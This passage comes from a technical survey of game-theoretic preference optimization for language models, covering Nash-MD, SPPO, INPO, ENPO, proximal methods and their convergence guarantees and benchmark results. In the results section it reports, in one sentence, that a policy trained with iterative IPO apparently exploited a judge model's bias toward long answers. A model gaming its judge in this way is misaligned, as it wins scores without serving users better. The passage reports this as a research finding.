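The bound also follows directly from the definition of regret. A policy's margin against itself is zero, so the learner's total margin in self-play is zero. Its regret is therefore the total margin of the best fixed response over the T policies, which is T times that response's margin over their average. The best opponent's margin over the average policy is then Reg(T)/T, and the duality gap is the sum of this margin for both players, 2Reg(T)/T.

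Here are 20 rounds of multiplicative weights on the example, with η = 2. Against uniform play, the margins of A, B and C are −0.067, −0.067 and +0.133, so after one update their probabilities are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43.

| Round | Policy (A, B, C) | Highest win rate against it | Average so far (A, B, C) | Highest win rate against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 56.7% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 56.7% |
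| 5 | 0.08, 0.30, 0.62 | 54.6% | 0.21, 0.29, 0.50 | 53.4% |
| 10 | 0.02, 0.68, 0.30 | 54.4% | 0.12, 0.40, 0.48 | 52.4% |
| 15 | 0.13, 0.80, 0.08 | 63.6% | 0.10, 0.53, 0.37 | 51.7% |
| 20 | 0.65, 0.18, 0.17 | 67.8% | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 51.3% |

The policy moves towards C, then B, then A, in widening swings. Its average approaches the minimax winner, which gives the three responses probabilities of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33.

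Swamy and colleagues prove that, with K possible responses, multiplicative weights has a duality gap of at most 8·√(log K/T) after T rounds. For three responses, this guarantees that after about 1,800 rounds no opponent wins more than 55% of the time, so the example does far better than the bound guarantees. They also prove a faster rate, of order 1/T, when one policy beats every other by a clear margin. Ha proves a 1/T rate without that condition for *Optimistic Hedge*, a version of multiplicative weights that uses the latest result to predict the next one. Ha doesn't specify how the constant in this bound depends on the number of responses, and the learner must see every response's expected result in each round, not just a sample of comparisons.

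### Why the final policy matters

All these guarantees apply to the average policy. To deploy it, a developer would have to keep the model from every round and pick one at random for each answer, or train a new model to imitate the mixture. Averaging the networks' parameters is easy but doesn't generally give the average of their policies. In practice, developers deploy one model, usually the last. In the example, the last policy loses to C 68% of the time. Swamy and colleagues' practical version of SPO returns the single policy that does best on validation data, and the theorem doesn't cover that policy.

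A KL penalty can stop the cycling, because it pulls each policy back towards a fixed point. With step size η, self-play in the penalized game has the update

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t)).

If the exponent ηβ is zero, this is multiplicative weights again.

With β = 0.1, a uniform reference policy and η = 4 (the same step as before, since a change in win rate is half the change in margin), the policy in round 10 has probabilities 0.20, 0.37 and 0.43. These are within about 0.01 of the penalized equilibrium, and the remaining distance shrinks by roughly a quarter per round. No averaging is needed, but this equilibrium is not the minimax winner.

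### How Nash-MD, SPPO and INPO update a language model

**Nash-MD**, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, changes the opponent. It first mixes the current policy with the reference policy,

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ),

and then takes a multiplicative-weights step from this mixture and against it:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_mix)).

Each round reduces the KL divergence from the equilibrium by a fraction ηβ and adds an error of at most 2η². With steps that shrink over time, the final policy's divergence is at most 8/(β²(T+1)). Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 1.25 million at β = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used for summarization.

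A language model can't carry out this update exactly, so the practical version draws one response from the current policy and one from an approximate mixture, and follows the gradient

∇log π(y|x) · (P(y beats y′ | x) − ½ − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))).

Munos and colleagues first train a preference model, then use it to compute P. Replacing P with a single human label would give the same gradient on average, but with more noise, and people would have to label new pairs throughout training.

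**SPPO** is from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. It turns multiplicative weights into a regression problem. For each sampled response, it fits

log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) to η · (P(y beats π_t | x) − ½).

A response that wins half the time should keep its probability. The ½ approximates the normalizing constant and is accurate when η is small. The loss sets separate targets for the winner and the loser, whereas DPO only widens the gap between them and can do so by lowering both probabilities.

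To estimate win rates, SPPO samples five responses per prompt and compares them with each other using PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. It then trains on the best and worst responses. Its guarantee, a duality gap of order 1/√T, applies to the average policy and requires a step size η of order 1/√T, but the experiments set η to 1,000 and deploy the last policy. A response that is certain to beat the other four has an estimated win rate of 0.9, counting a tie with itself, so the target is to make it e⁴⁰⁰ times as likely. Training can't get near that, so how far the policy moves probably depends more on the learning rate and the number of training steps than on the target.

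SPPO has no penalty for leaving the reference policy. *RSPO* (2025) points out that over several iterations the policy can therefore drift far from the reference policy, to responses on which a small preference model is unreliable. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts SPPO's regression target for how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are, which the original target ignores.

**INPO** removes the need to estimate win rates. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, start from the penalized self-play update above. Comparing two responses cancels the normalizing constant, as in DPO, and leaves an equation in which the only unknowns are the two win rates against π_t. They replace the difference between these win rates with a constant and minimize

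[ log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − ηβ·log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) − (1−ηβ)·log(π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)) − η/2 ]²

over labelled pairs. This works because the second response is itself a random draw from π_t. A label on the pair is then an unbiased, if noisy, measurement of how often the first response beats π_t, and unbiased noise doesn't move the minimum of a squared loss. One comparison per pair is enough, and human judges could supply it.

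The argument requires both responses to be ordinary samples from the current policy, but in the experiments INPO samples eight responses, runs an eleven-comparison tournament and trains on the overall winner and loser. Minimising the loss on such pairs no longer gives the update analysed in the theory.

With exact updates, the average policy's duality gap shrinks like 1/√T, and the last policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 32C²/(β²(T+1)). Here T is the number of rounds, not the number of comparisons, C is the larger of 1 and βB, and B bounds the log ratio between any policy and the reference policy. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that standard iterative methods of this kind can have regret exponential in 1/β when the learner has to estimate everything from its own samples.

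| Method | Opponent in each update | What the judge must supply | Policy that the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | current policy | comparisons among several samples | average |
| Nash-MD | mixture of current and reference policies | win probabilities from a trained preference model | last |
| SPPO | current policy | estimated win rates, from a preference model in practice | average |
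| INPO | current policy | one comparison per pair | last |

### Proximal-point, extragradient and magnetic methods

Multiplicative weights spirals outwards because each step responds to the opponent's current policy, but the opponent has moved by the time the step takes effect. A *proximal-point* method instead computes a new policy that is a good reply to itself and stays near the old one. In round k, it solves the game with an extra penalty of weight β/s for moving away from π_k, where s is the step size.

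Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the KL divergence from the penalized equilibrium then falls at least as fast as (1 + s/2)^(−k) over k rounds, down to a floor set by how accurately each round's game is solved. With a step size of s = 1, twelve rounds reduce it a hundredfold. Smaller steps make each game easier to solve by increasing its total penalty weight, but they require more rounds. At β = 0.01, reducing s from 1 to 0.1 raises the weight from 0.02 to 0.11, and the same hundredfold reduction then takes 95 rounds.

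An *extragradient* method approximates a proximal step with two ordinary ones. It takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, then returns to the starting policy and uses those win rates to take the real step. This requires two sets of comparisons per round. *Optimistic* methods need only one, because they use the previous round's win rates in place of the trial step's.

The difference is easy to calculate near the minimax winner of the A, B, C example, with no KL penalty and η = 2. Each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about:

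- 1.08 with multiplicative weights
- 0.93 with a proximal or an extragradient step
- 0.89 with an optimistic step, once the first rounds have passed.

A constant factor below 1 means the policy itself converges exponentially. Munos and colleagues mention such rates for earlier extragradient and optimistic methods in unconstrained spaces. For the penalized preference game, Tiapkin and colleagues note that extragradient-style methods choose s in proportion to β, so that two steps are enough to solve each round's game. Under the proximal-point bound, the number of rounds needed to reach a divergence of ε then grows like (1/β)·log(1/ε).

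*Magnetic* methods add a pull towards a fixed policy, called the magnet. The penalized update that settled within ten rounds above is essentially magnetic, with the reference policy as the magnet, and INPO's 1/T bound applies to it. A learner can reach the unpenalized minimax winner by changing the magnet. COMAL, as Tiapkin and colleagues describe it, solves a penalized game, makes the solution the new reference policy and repeats. Its guarantee is asymptotic, without a rate.

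Most of these proofs treat the policy as a list of probabilities that the learner can set directly. Tiapkin and colleagues study policies with parameters, trained on noisy gradients. For plain self-play, they can prove that the last policy converges if β is large enough, but they don't know whether this condition is necessary. Adding proximal steps removes the condition. The number of comparisons then grows like 1/ε² for a single prompt, where ε now measures how much the best opponent could gain. For many prompts, it grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many comparisons, unless the reference policy meets a stricter condition.

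Like INPO, the practical algorithm, Nash Prox, uses a pairwise squared loss and can learn from one comparison per pair. It penalizes distance from the reference policy and from a slowly updated copy of the model, whose parameters are a moving average of the trained model's parameters.

### SPO on control tasks

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated robots, not language models. SPO samples several attempts at a task, has a judge compare them, and uses each attempt's share of wins as its reward in an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. To save computation, it compares each new attempt with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. The baseline is identical except that it continually trains a reward model on the same kind of comparisons.

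With three options and three groups of judges whose combined preferences formed cycles, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly. Training with a reward model produced a policy that nearly always chose one option. A second test compared a four-legged robot's final positions. Each position lost to those in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the position farther from the centre won. During training, the robot swept out full circles at a radius of about 10. Its positions were therefore evenly spread on average, as symmetry requires of the minimax winner, but the policy at any single checkpoint would presumably move the robot mostly in one direction.

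When preferences followed a true reward without noise, SPO learned as fast as the baseline or faster, even though a reward model is ideal for that case. When the judge sometimes gave the wrong answer, SPO matched the baseline on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages errors over many comparisons, while SPO passes them straight into the reward. The argument for dropping the reward model is therefore weaker for human labels, which are noisy.

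SPO did better than the reward-model baseline on a task that no reward for individual steps can describe. The task was to score as highly as possible overall while staying under a limit in the last quarter. SPO consistently learned to take advantage of having no limit in the first three quarters, but the baseline often didn't. These comparisons used ten random seeds.

### Results on language models

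Munos and colleagues compared summarization policies with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Their best Nash-MD run beat a reward-based baseline 59.8% of the time and plain self-play 59.2% of the time. Its training opponent was mostly the current policy, with a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy. Plain self-play won only 48.9% of the time against the reward-based baseline. A policy trained only to beat the fixed starting model did worst, winning 16% of the time against the best Nash-MD run. Munos and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to show that one approach is superior, because the reward and preference models may differ in quality and they did little tuning.

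They also tried averaging parameters over training. The averaged policy beat the last one 66% of the time in one run and 48% in another, so the last policy is not always the best one to deploy.

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with SPPO for three iterations and compared the result with a public model that others had trained from Mistral-7B-Instruct with iterative DPO.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Iterative DPO | SPPO |
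|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 17.11 | 26.39 | 28.53 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 20.7 | 23.3 |
| MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.58 | 7.59 |
| Average of six academic tests | 65.74 | 66.31 | 66.40 |

The lead on AlpacaEval 2 is 2.1 points, but according to Xie and colleagues, changing the random seed can move such win rates by 3 to 4 points. The scores in the last two rows are practically the same. SPPO had a larger lead, 6.2 points, over Wu and colleagues' own iterative DPO run, which got worse in the third iteration.

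Wu and colleagues also found that estimating win rates from just the chosen pair instead of all five responses lowered the final score only from 28.53 to 28.26, so accurate win rates seem to matter little here. When PairRM judged the final models, a rival method, iterative IPO, beat SPPO, although IPO scored 8.5 points lower on AlpacaEval 2. They suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers. A policy can do well in the preference game and still be worse if the judge that defines the game is biased.

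INPO's reported gains are much larger. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model for three iterations with two kinds of judge, a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model.

| Method | Judge | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| INPO | reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
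| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

INPO leads iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 14.1 points with the preference model as judge and by 9.3 points with the reward model. The usual argument for the game is that preferences can form cycles, but a reward model's preferences can't. About two thirds of the gain therefore remains when that argument doesn't apply. INPO also uses a squared loss and stays close to the latest policy, and either could help under any kind of preferences. Removing the pull towards the reference policy lowered the score by only 1.0 points.

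The baseline may also be weak. Chen and colleagues' iterative DPO run, also on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, scored 36.1 on the same benchmark, though its starting checkpoint and data may have differed. On other benchmarks, INPO leads iterative DPO by only 0.14 on MT-Bench and 1.2 points on the average of six academic tests (60.0 against 58.8), and it trails by half a point on grade-school mathematics. In the same experiments, SPPO scored slightly below iterative DPO on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

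Tiapkin and colleagues made a more direct comparison with *online* DPO. They trained Gemma-3-4B with a 2-billion-parameter pairwise judge and evaluated it with a separate 27-billion-parameter judge. Nash Prox beat online DPO 53.4% of the time (± 1.7 points) and online IPO 56.3% of the time. Online IPO, plain self-play in the penalized game, won only 47.2% of the time against online DPO, so aiming for an equilibrium was not enough by itself to beat a method that assumes a reward. The comparison left out Nash-MD and an extragradient method, EGPO, because the existing code would have needed around 1,000 GPU-hours for each configuration. For Nash-MD, the bottleneck was sampling from the mixture.

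In synthetic games built with cyclic preferences, which no reward function can represent, Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium and online DPO diverged. In a test with ordinary chat prompts, Nash Prox beat DPO by only a few points.

Another way to handle the average policy is to run self-play at inference time. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, sample N responses to a prompt, query a preference model on every pair, and play the game over those N responses alone. The average policy is then a list of N probabilities, which takes little memory to store, so there is no need to rely on the last iterate. They report win rates well above the starting model's on three datasets, and equal to a fine-tuned model's on summarization.

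They guarantee a duality gap of at most 5εC, where ε is the preference model's error and C is one over the probability of the reference policy's rarest response. C is extremely large for free text, so the bound is useful only when there are few possible answers. The method also needs N(N−1)/2 comparisons for every prompt it answers, or 120 when N is 16, whereas a trained policy needs none once deployed.

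## Exploration when the goal is an equilibrium

Most of the self-play guarantees in the previous section assume the learner has access to the probability that any given response beats the current policy. Munos and colleagues fit a preference model beforehand and then treat it as exact. A learner that chooses and collects its own comparisons can misjudge which of two responses is preferred and never correct the error.

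In the cyclic example, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 80% of the time. Suppose the learner has compared A with B and A with C many times, but never B with C. Since C beats A and A beats B, it infers that C also beats B, and its estimated equilibrium is to always give C. Self-play then compares C with C, which gives no new information. B looks like the worst of the three, so a search for good responses is unlikely to try it. But the learner needs to compare B with C to discover that B usually wins.

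Under the Bradley-Terry model, the guess about B and C would have been correct, because two reward differences determine the third. With 100 responses, a reward-based learner has 99 differences to estimate, whereas without the Bradley-Terry assumption there are 4,950 separate win rates.

The same difficulty appears with a fixed dataset. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee for this case that requires the data to cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent. They doubt that real datasets meet this requirement. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models, with 7 and 2 billion parameters, so data from one model provides little information about the other's responses.

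### A second policy that searches for weaknesses

Ye and colleagues therefore collect data online with two policies, a main agent and an *enhancer*. Each round works as follows:

1. Fit a preference function P̂ to all labels so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Set the main agent to the equilibrium of the KL-penalized game in which P̂ gives the win rates.
3. Set the enhancer to the policy whose result against the main agent is most uncertain.
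4. Collect a batch of comparisons between the two policies' responses.

For a candidate enhancer π′ and main agent π_t, the uncertainty is

max over P of |P(π_t beats π′) − P̂(π_t beats π′)| / √(λ + D(P)),

where D(P) adds up the average squared differences between P and P̂ on the pairs from each earlier round, and λ is a small constant. The ratio is large if some preference function agrees with P̂ on the recorded pairs but predicts a different result against π′. In the example, a function under which B beats C agrees with P̂ on every recorded pair, so the enhancer gives B.

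The number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the equilibrium, measured against a worst-case opponent, grows like d²·log(N)/ε², where N is the number of candidate preference functions and d measures how often new pairs can reveal differences between functions that agree on earlier pairs. This growth rate has no factor exponential in 1/β. For d = 10, N = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's settings are 20 rounds of about 490,000 comparisons each.

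The second step requires a *minimax oracle*, a procedure that solves the game exactly for any preference function. The third step requires a search over all policies. Neither is feasible for a language model, so the practical version approximates the equilibrium by self-play. Its enhancer takes four samples from the main agent and picks the one the judge ranks highest, which is not necessarily one whose result is uncertain.

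Three iterations raised Zephyr-7B-SFT's AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.6 to 17.7, while offline DPO reached 9.3 and offline IPO reached 9.4. Both baselines trained on a fixed dataset, so the comparison doesn't separate the enhancer's contribution from the benefit of fresh data.

### How INPO gets stuck

INPO, the iterative method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids the preference model and the oracle by drawing both responses from the current policy. Nan and colleagues prove that this can fail for a time exponential in 1/β. Their example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C. A always beats B, B always beats C, and A and C are evenly matched. The reference policy gives A and C with probability q = exp(−1/(4β)) each, and otherwise gives B.

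If both responses in a pair are B, all the log ratios in INPO's loss are zero, and the loss is η²/4 whatever the policy is. INPO then has no reason to leave the reference policy. The chance that a batch of n pairs contains any A or C is at most 4nq. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy hasn't moved after T rounds, provided that

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · exp(1/(4β)).

With δ = 0.5, this allows a stall of about 33,500 comparisons at β = 0.02 and about 9 billion at β = 0.01.

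Throughout the stall, the duality gap is at least 2β·KL(π_ref ‖ π⋆). Nan and colleagues call this bound a constant. It stays the same across rounds but shrinks with β, from 0.14 at β = 0.02 to 0.09 at β = 0.01. The proof derives the bound by using the equilibrium policy as the opponent. An opponent that always gives A does better, because it wins almost every comparison and its penalty is ¼. This leaves it ¼ above an even result and makes the duality gap ½ at any small β.

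The example resembles the one that stalls online DPO but avoids one objection to it, that the learner had only two policies to choose from. Here the class includes every policy that the exact updates produce on the way from the reference policy to the equilibrium, about 36,000 policies at β = 0.02. As in the earlier example, though, the responses have nothing in common.

### ENPO step by step

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), from the same paper, adds an explorer to iterative training without fitting a preference model. In round t:

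1. Draw t pairs, each with one response from an earlier policy, π_{t−2}, and one from the latest explorer. Add them to the record of all earlier pairs.
2. Compare every response in the record with t fresh samples from the latest policy, π_{t−1}. The share of wins is the estimated win rate P̂(y).
3. Draw t more responses ỹ from π_{t−1}, and choose as π_t the policy that minimizes L(π) − α_t·Σ log π(ỹ).
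4. Choose a new explorer.

After T rounds, ENPO returns either an equal mix of its policies or the one with the smallest duality gap. L(π) adds up, over all rounds so far, the average over that round's pairs of

[ log(π(y)/π(y′)) − ηβ·log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) − (1−ηβ)·log(π_{t−1}(y)/π_{t−1}(y′)) − η·(P̂(y) − P̂(y′)) ]².

L is zero for the exact mirror-descent update, which is the penalized self-play step from the previous section, when the win rates are accurate. Unlike INPO, ENPO estimates the win rates directly, so its pairs can include responses that the current policy would almost never give.

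This takes many labels because the opponent changes every round and old win rates go out of date. Round t needs t²(t+1) comparisons, so the first 100 rounds need about 26 million in total.

The explorer π̃ maximizes

[ E_{π_{t−1}} log(π_t/π) − E_{π̃} log(π_t/π) ]² / (λ + Σ [ log(π_t(y)/π(y)) − log(π_t(y′)/π(y′)) ]²),

where the sum again averages over each round's pairs. The maximum is over both π̃ and a rival policy π. The denominator is small if the rival agrees with π_t about the relative probabilities of recorded responses. The numerator is large if the two disagree about the explorer's responses. Suppose every recorded pair compares A with C. A rival with the same ratio of A to C but a different probability for B then fits the record just as well, so the explorer gives B. Whether B is any good doesn't enter the calculation.

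### Why the likelihood term has the opposite sign to XPO's

XPO's exploration term lowers the probability of reference responses. By contrast, ENPO's term, −α_t·Σ log π(ỹ), raises the probability of the learner's own recent responses, which discourages the policy from moving away from them. Nan and colleagues call this term pessimistic.

The reason is in how the errors add up. Let π_t⋆ be the exact mirror-descent update and π any policy we want to compare with, such as the equilibrium. Then

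KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_t⋆) = E_{π_{t−1}}[log π_t⋆ − log π_t] + E[Δ(y, y′)], with y from π_{t−1} and y′ from π.

The left side is the extra distance from π caused by an inexact update. The first term on the right grows when the learner cuts the probability of its recent responses by more than the exact update would, and the likelihood term counters this directly. The second term is the error in the learner's update on pairs of its own responses and π's. The explorer's data are meant to reduce this error.

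In the cyclic example, one step of multiplicative weights from uniform play gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43. If the learner overshoots to 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60, its KL divergence from the minimax winner is 0.13 larger than after the exact step. The first term accounts for all of this increase, because the minimax winner plays C one third of the time, as uniform play does.

In XPO's decomposition, log π has the opposite sign, because a learner that underestimates the best achievable reward misses the chance to pursue it. The preference game has no such quantity to be optimistic about, since its value is always ½. ENPO therefore leaves exploration to the explorer and uses the likelihood term to stabilize the update.

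### What the exploring algorithms guarantee

ENPO's regret over T rounds is at most of order √(C·T)/β², up to logarithmic factors, where C measures coverability for pairs of responses, one from each of two policies. The theorem assumes that any two policies in the class assign each response log-probabilities within V/β of each other, and that the class contains the exact update from any policy not already close to the equilibrium. The bound avoids the exponential factor, but at β = 0.02, with V = 1.25 as in INPO's example, it guarantees an average shortfall below ½ only after more than 10¹⁵ rounds.

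Each round also needs more comparisons as the number of rounds grows. Reaching an average shortfall of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds, and the total number of comparisons grows as the fourth power of the number of rounds, or 1/ε⁸. Halving ε takes 256 times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues did not try to optimize the batch sizes, and they say that better sampling might reduce them.

Their second algorithm, BENPO, needs one comparison per round but brings back the preference model and the minimax oracle. It draws a response y from the estimated equilibrium π_t, then chooses the opponent's response y′ for which the result of the comparison is most uncertain. This follows from a bound on the duality gap:

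gap(π_t) ≤ (4/β) · E[ max over y′ of (P(y beats y′) − P̂(y beats y′))² ], with y from π_t.

The bound on the gap depends only on the errors on π_t's own responses, measured against the worst possible opponent. The KL penalty is why these errors are squared, and also why greedy sampling can have logarithmic regret. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.05 allows a gap of up to 0.1, and halving the error to 0.025 lowers that limit to 0.025.

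BENPO's regret is of order d·log(N·T)/β. With d = 10, N = 1,000 and β = 0.02, its average duality gap is below 0.05 after ten million comparisons. BENPO has the best combination of rates among these methods, but choosing y′ requires searching every possible response to the prompt, which is infeasible for free text.

### Preferences with a bilinear form

A learner could avoid estimating thousands of separate win rates if preferences had some structure that still allowed cycles. The *generalized bilinear preference model*, which Lee and colleagues analyse, describes each response by d known features φ(y) and sets

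P(y beats y′) = μ( φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′) ),

where μ is a known function such as the logistic. The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. This makes the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1. If A, B and C each have their own feature, the entries of Θ are the log-odds of the three contests, 0.85, 0.41 and 1.39, with signs that show who wins. If one feature is constant, Bradley-Terry with a linear reward is a special case.

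With d features, Θ has d(d−1)/2 free entries, or 4,950 for 100 features. The number of features can be far smaller than the number of responses, but there is no improvement if every response needs its own feature. Also assuming that Θ has rank at most 2r, for a small r, limits the number of independent patterns in the preferences. Any cycle among three responses can be represented with r = 1.

Lee and colleagues prove that the duality gap is again at most proportional to the squared estimation error. Their proof works for any strongly convex penalty, so the fast rates are not limited to KL. Their greedy algorithm explores by using a fixed, diverse policy as the opponent. If that policy is varied enough, the data eventually cover every direction in which the estimate could be wrong.

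Their second algorithm, explore-then-commit, draws both responses from the exploration policy for a set number of rounds. It then fits a low-rank Θ, solves the game once and uses the resulting policy for the remaining rounds. Its regret bound has no explicit power of d, but it contains 1/C_min², where C_min again measures the variety of the exploration policy's responses. Since C_min can't exceed 1/d, this factor is at least d². The theorem also requires at least about d·r/C_min⁴ rounds, which is ten billion or more for 100 features, although the algorithm is meant for cases where data are scarce relative to d.

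The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, except where regret is itself logarithmic.

| Method | What it fits | Source of the opponent's response | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | policy only | current policy | can stall for exp(1/(4β)) comparisons |
| Ye and colleagues | preference function | most uncertain policy | within ε after d²/ε² comparisons |
| ENPO | policy only | policy in poorly covered regions | regret √(C·T)/β², with about t³ comparisons in round t |
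| BENPO | preference function | most uncertain response | regret d·log T/β |
| Bilinear, greedy | matrix Θ | fixed diverse policy | regret d⁴·(log T)²/(β·C_min) or d²·√(T/C_min), whichever is smaller |
| Bilinear, explore-then-commit | low-rank Θ | fixed diverse policy, then the learned policy | regret √(r·T/β)/C_min² or (r·T²)^(1/3)/C_min^(4/3), depending on how long it explores |

### The practical version on Llama-3

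Nan and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm, Direct ENPO (DENPO). For each prompt it draws one response from the learner and one from the explorer, and compares both with the same four samples from the current policy. It keeps the likelihood term but not the search for poorly covered regions. Instead, it trains the explorer with a DPO loss in which the winner of each pair is the response whose log-probability the latest policy update increased more. The objective behind that loss has the solution

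π̃(y) ∝ π_{t−1}(y) · (π_t(y)/π_{t−1}(y))^(1/b),

where b is the strength of a KL penalty. With b = ½, if an update raises a response's probability from 10% to 20%, the explorer gives it 36% of the time. DENPO's explorer therefore extends the latest change in the policy when b is below 1, much as one half of Shi, Zhou and Du's mixed sampler does. The record of past comparisons no longer determines where it explores.

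They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations on 20,000 prompts each, with a reward model as the judge. The table gives averages over three training runs. AlpacaEval 2 has two columns, one for each grader.

| Method | Step size η | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 34.8 | 28.6 | 36.4 | 6.64 |
| XPO | – | 47.1 | 40.8 | 45.3 | 6.91 |
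| INPO | 133 | 53.7 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 6.99 |
| INPO | 533 | 46.3 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 6.47 |
| INPO | 1,067 | 30.2 | 26.8 | 17.7 | 5.38 |
| DENPO | 133 | 52.0 | 44.3 | 50.7 | 6.93 |
| DENPO | 533 | 57.6 | 47.5 | 51.4 | 7.04 |
| DENPO | 1,067 | 58.3 | 47.9 | 55.1 | 7.04 |

The best DENPO setting beats the best INPO setting by 4.6 points with GPT-4o mini as the grader, by 2.1 points with the other grader, and by 4.3 points on Arena-Hard. The standard deviations between runs are 1.0 to 2.2 points for DENPO and 0.4 to 1.9 for INPO, so the 4.6-point lead is the clearest.

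At the smallest step size, DENPO scores slightly below INPO on every measure. It does better at large step sizes, where INPO's scores drop sharply. This pattern suggests that the gain comes more from stabilization than from discovery, and the likelihood term is the part of DENPO designed to stabilize. Every DENPO run in the table uses both the likelihood term and the explorer, so we can't tell from the table how much the explorer adds. The largest step size is also paired with the smallest β (0.000625 instead of 0.0025), so we can't separate the effects of the two settings.

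The lower bound doesn't explain INPO's results either. At β = 0.0025 it would allow a stall of more than 10⁴² comparisons, yet INPO gained 19 points with the first grader in three iterations. Llama-3 evidently produces useful alternatives far more often than the reference policy in the example does. The experiment also doesn't test cyclic preferences, because its judge is a reward model.

After two iterations and 320,000 comparisons, DENPO outperformed INPO on all four measures, even though INPO had run for three iterations and used 600,000 comparisons. Some of this reduction in labels comes from dropping INPO's tournament, which uses ten comparisons per prompt to choose a training pair.

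Training the explorer roughly doubles the computation per iteration, from INPO's 7.2 GPU-hours to 15.9. In one run, Nan and colleagues gave INPO six iterations to roughly match the computation of DENPO's three. INPO got worse with the extra training, and its best checkpoint scored 54.0 with the GPT-4o mini grader, compared with 57.9 for DENPO. INPO's best step size was the smallest they tried, so a smaller one might have narrowed the difference.

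## Learning multi-step tasks from comparisons without estimating a reward

The methods described so far treat a response as a single choice, or as a string of tokens in which adding a token has only one possible result. When a language model searches the web, talks to a user or controls a robot, the environment may respond to the same action in different ways, and the model acts again after each response. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt, including the situations (*states*) the model passed through and the actions it took. Judges compare whole trajectories.

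### Why DPO fails when the environment is random

*From r to Q* (2024) extended DPO from whole responses to individual tokens, relying on the same cancellation of intermediate values as the analysis of XPO. Let V(s) be the best achievable reward, less the KL penalty, from state s onwards. For any trajectory,

total reward = V(s₁) + β·Σ log(π⋆(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) + Σ (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})]).

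The last sum measures luck, or how much better each new state was than expected given the action. Unlike V(s₁), this sum doesn't cancel when comparing two trajectories that start from the same state. It is always zero in text generation. DPO leaves it out, so when transitions are random, DPO attributes the effects of luck to the actions.

Suppose an agent can answer from memory for a reward of 1, or call an unreliable tool that leads to a reward of 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The tool is worth 2 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges almost always prefer the tool attempt when the tool works and prefer it 27% of the time when it doesn't, so they prefer it 42% of the time overall. DPO can fit only the overall rate, because the agent takes the same action in both cases. DPO therefore estimates that memory is better by 0.34 points, when the tool is really better by 1 point.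 With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that chooses each option half the time, the policy trained with DPO calls the tool 3% of the time, whereas a policy optimized for the true average rewards would call it over 99.99% of the time.

Neither more data nor online collection fixes the error. A reward model avoids it because it can score the three outcomes as 10, 0 and 1, and reinforcement learning then averages those scores over outcomes. The error therefore comes from DPO's shortcut, not from the Bradley-Terry model.

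A tool that always returns the same result for the same input, such as a calculator, causes no trouble. For the general case, the regret analysis in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) includes the luck term. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related problem, that the normalizing constant no longer cancels over several turns. Its loss, DMPO, penalizes changes in how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there, and corrects for differences in trajectory length. The paper reports gains on three datasets of multi-turn agent tasks. It is less clear that DMPO accounts for luck, since it still applies a Bradley-Terry model to whole trajectories.

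### The zeroth-order policy gradient

The zeroth-order method of Zhang and Ying, ZPG, needs no formula for the optimal policy. For a policy with d parameters, written θ, each step works as follows:

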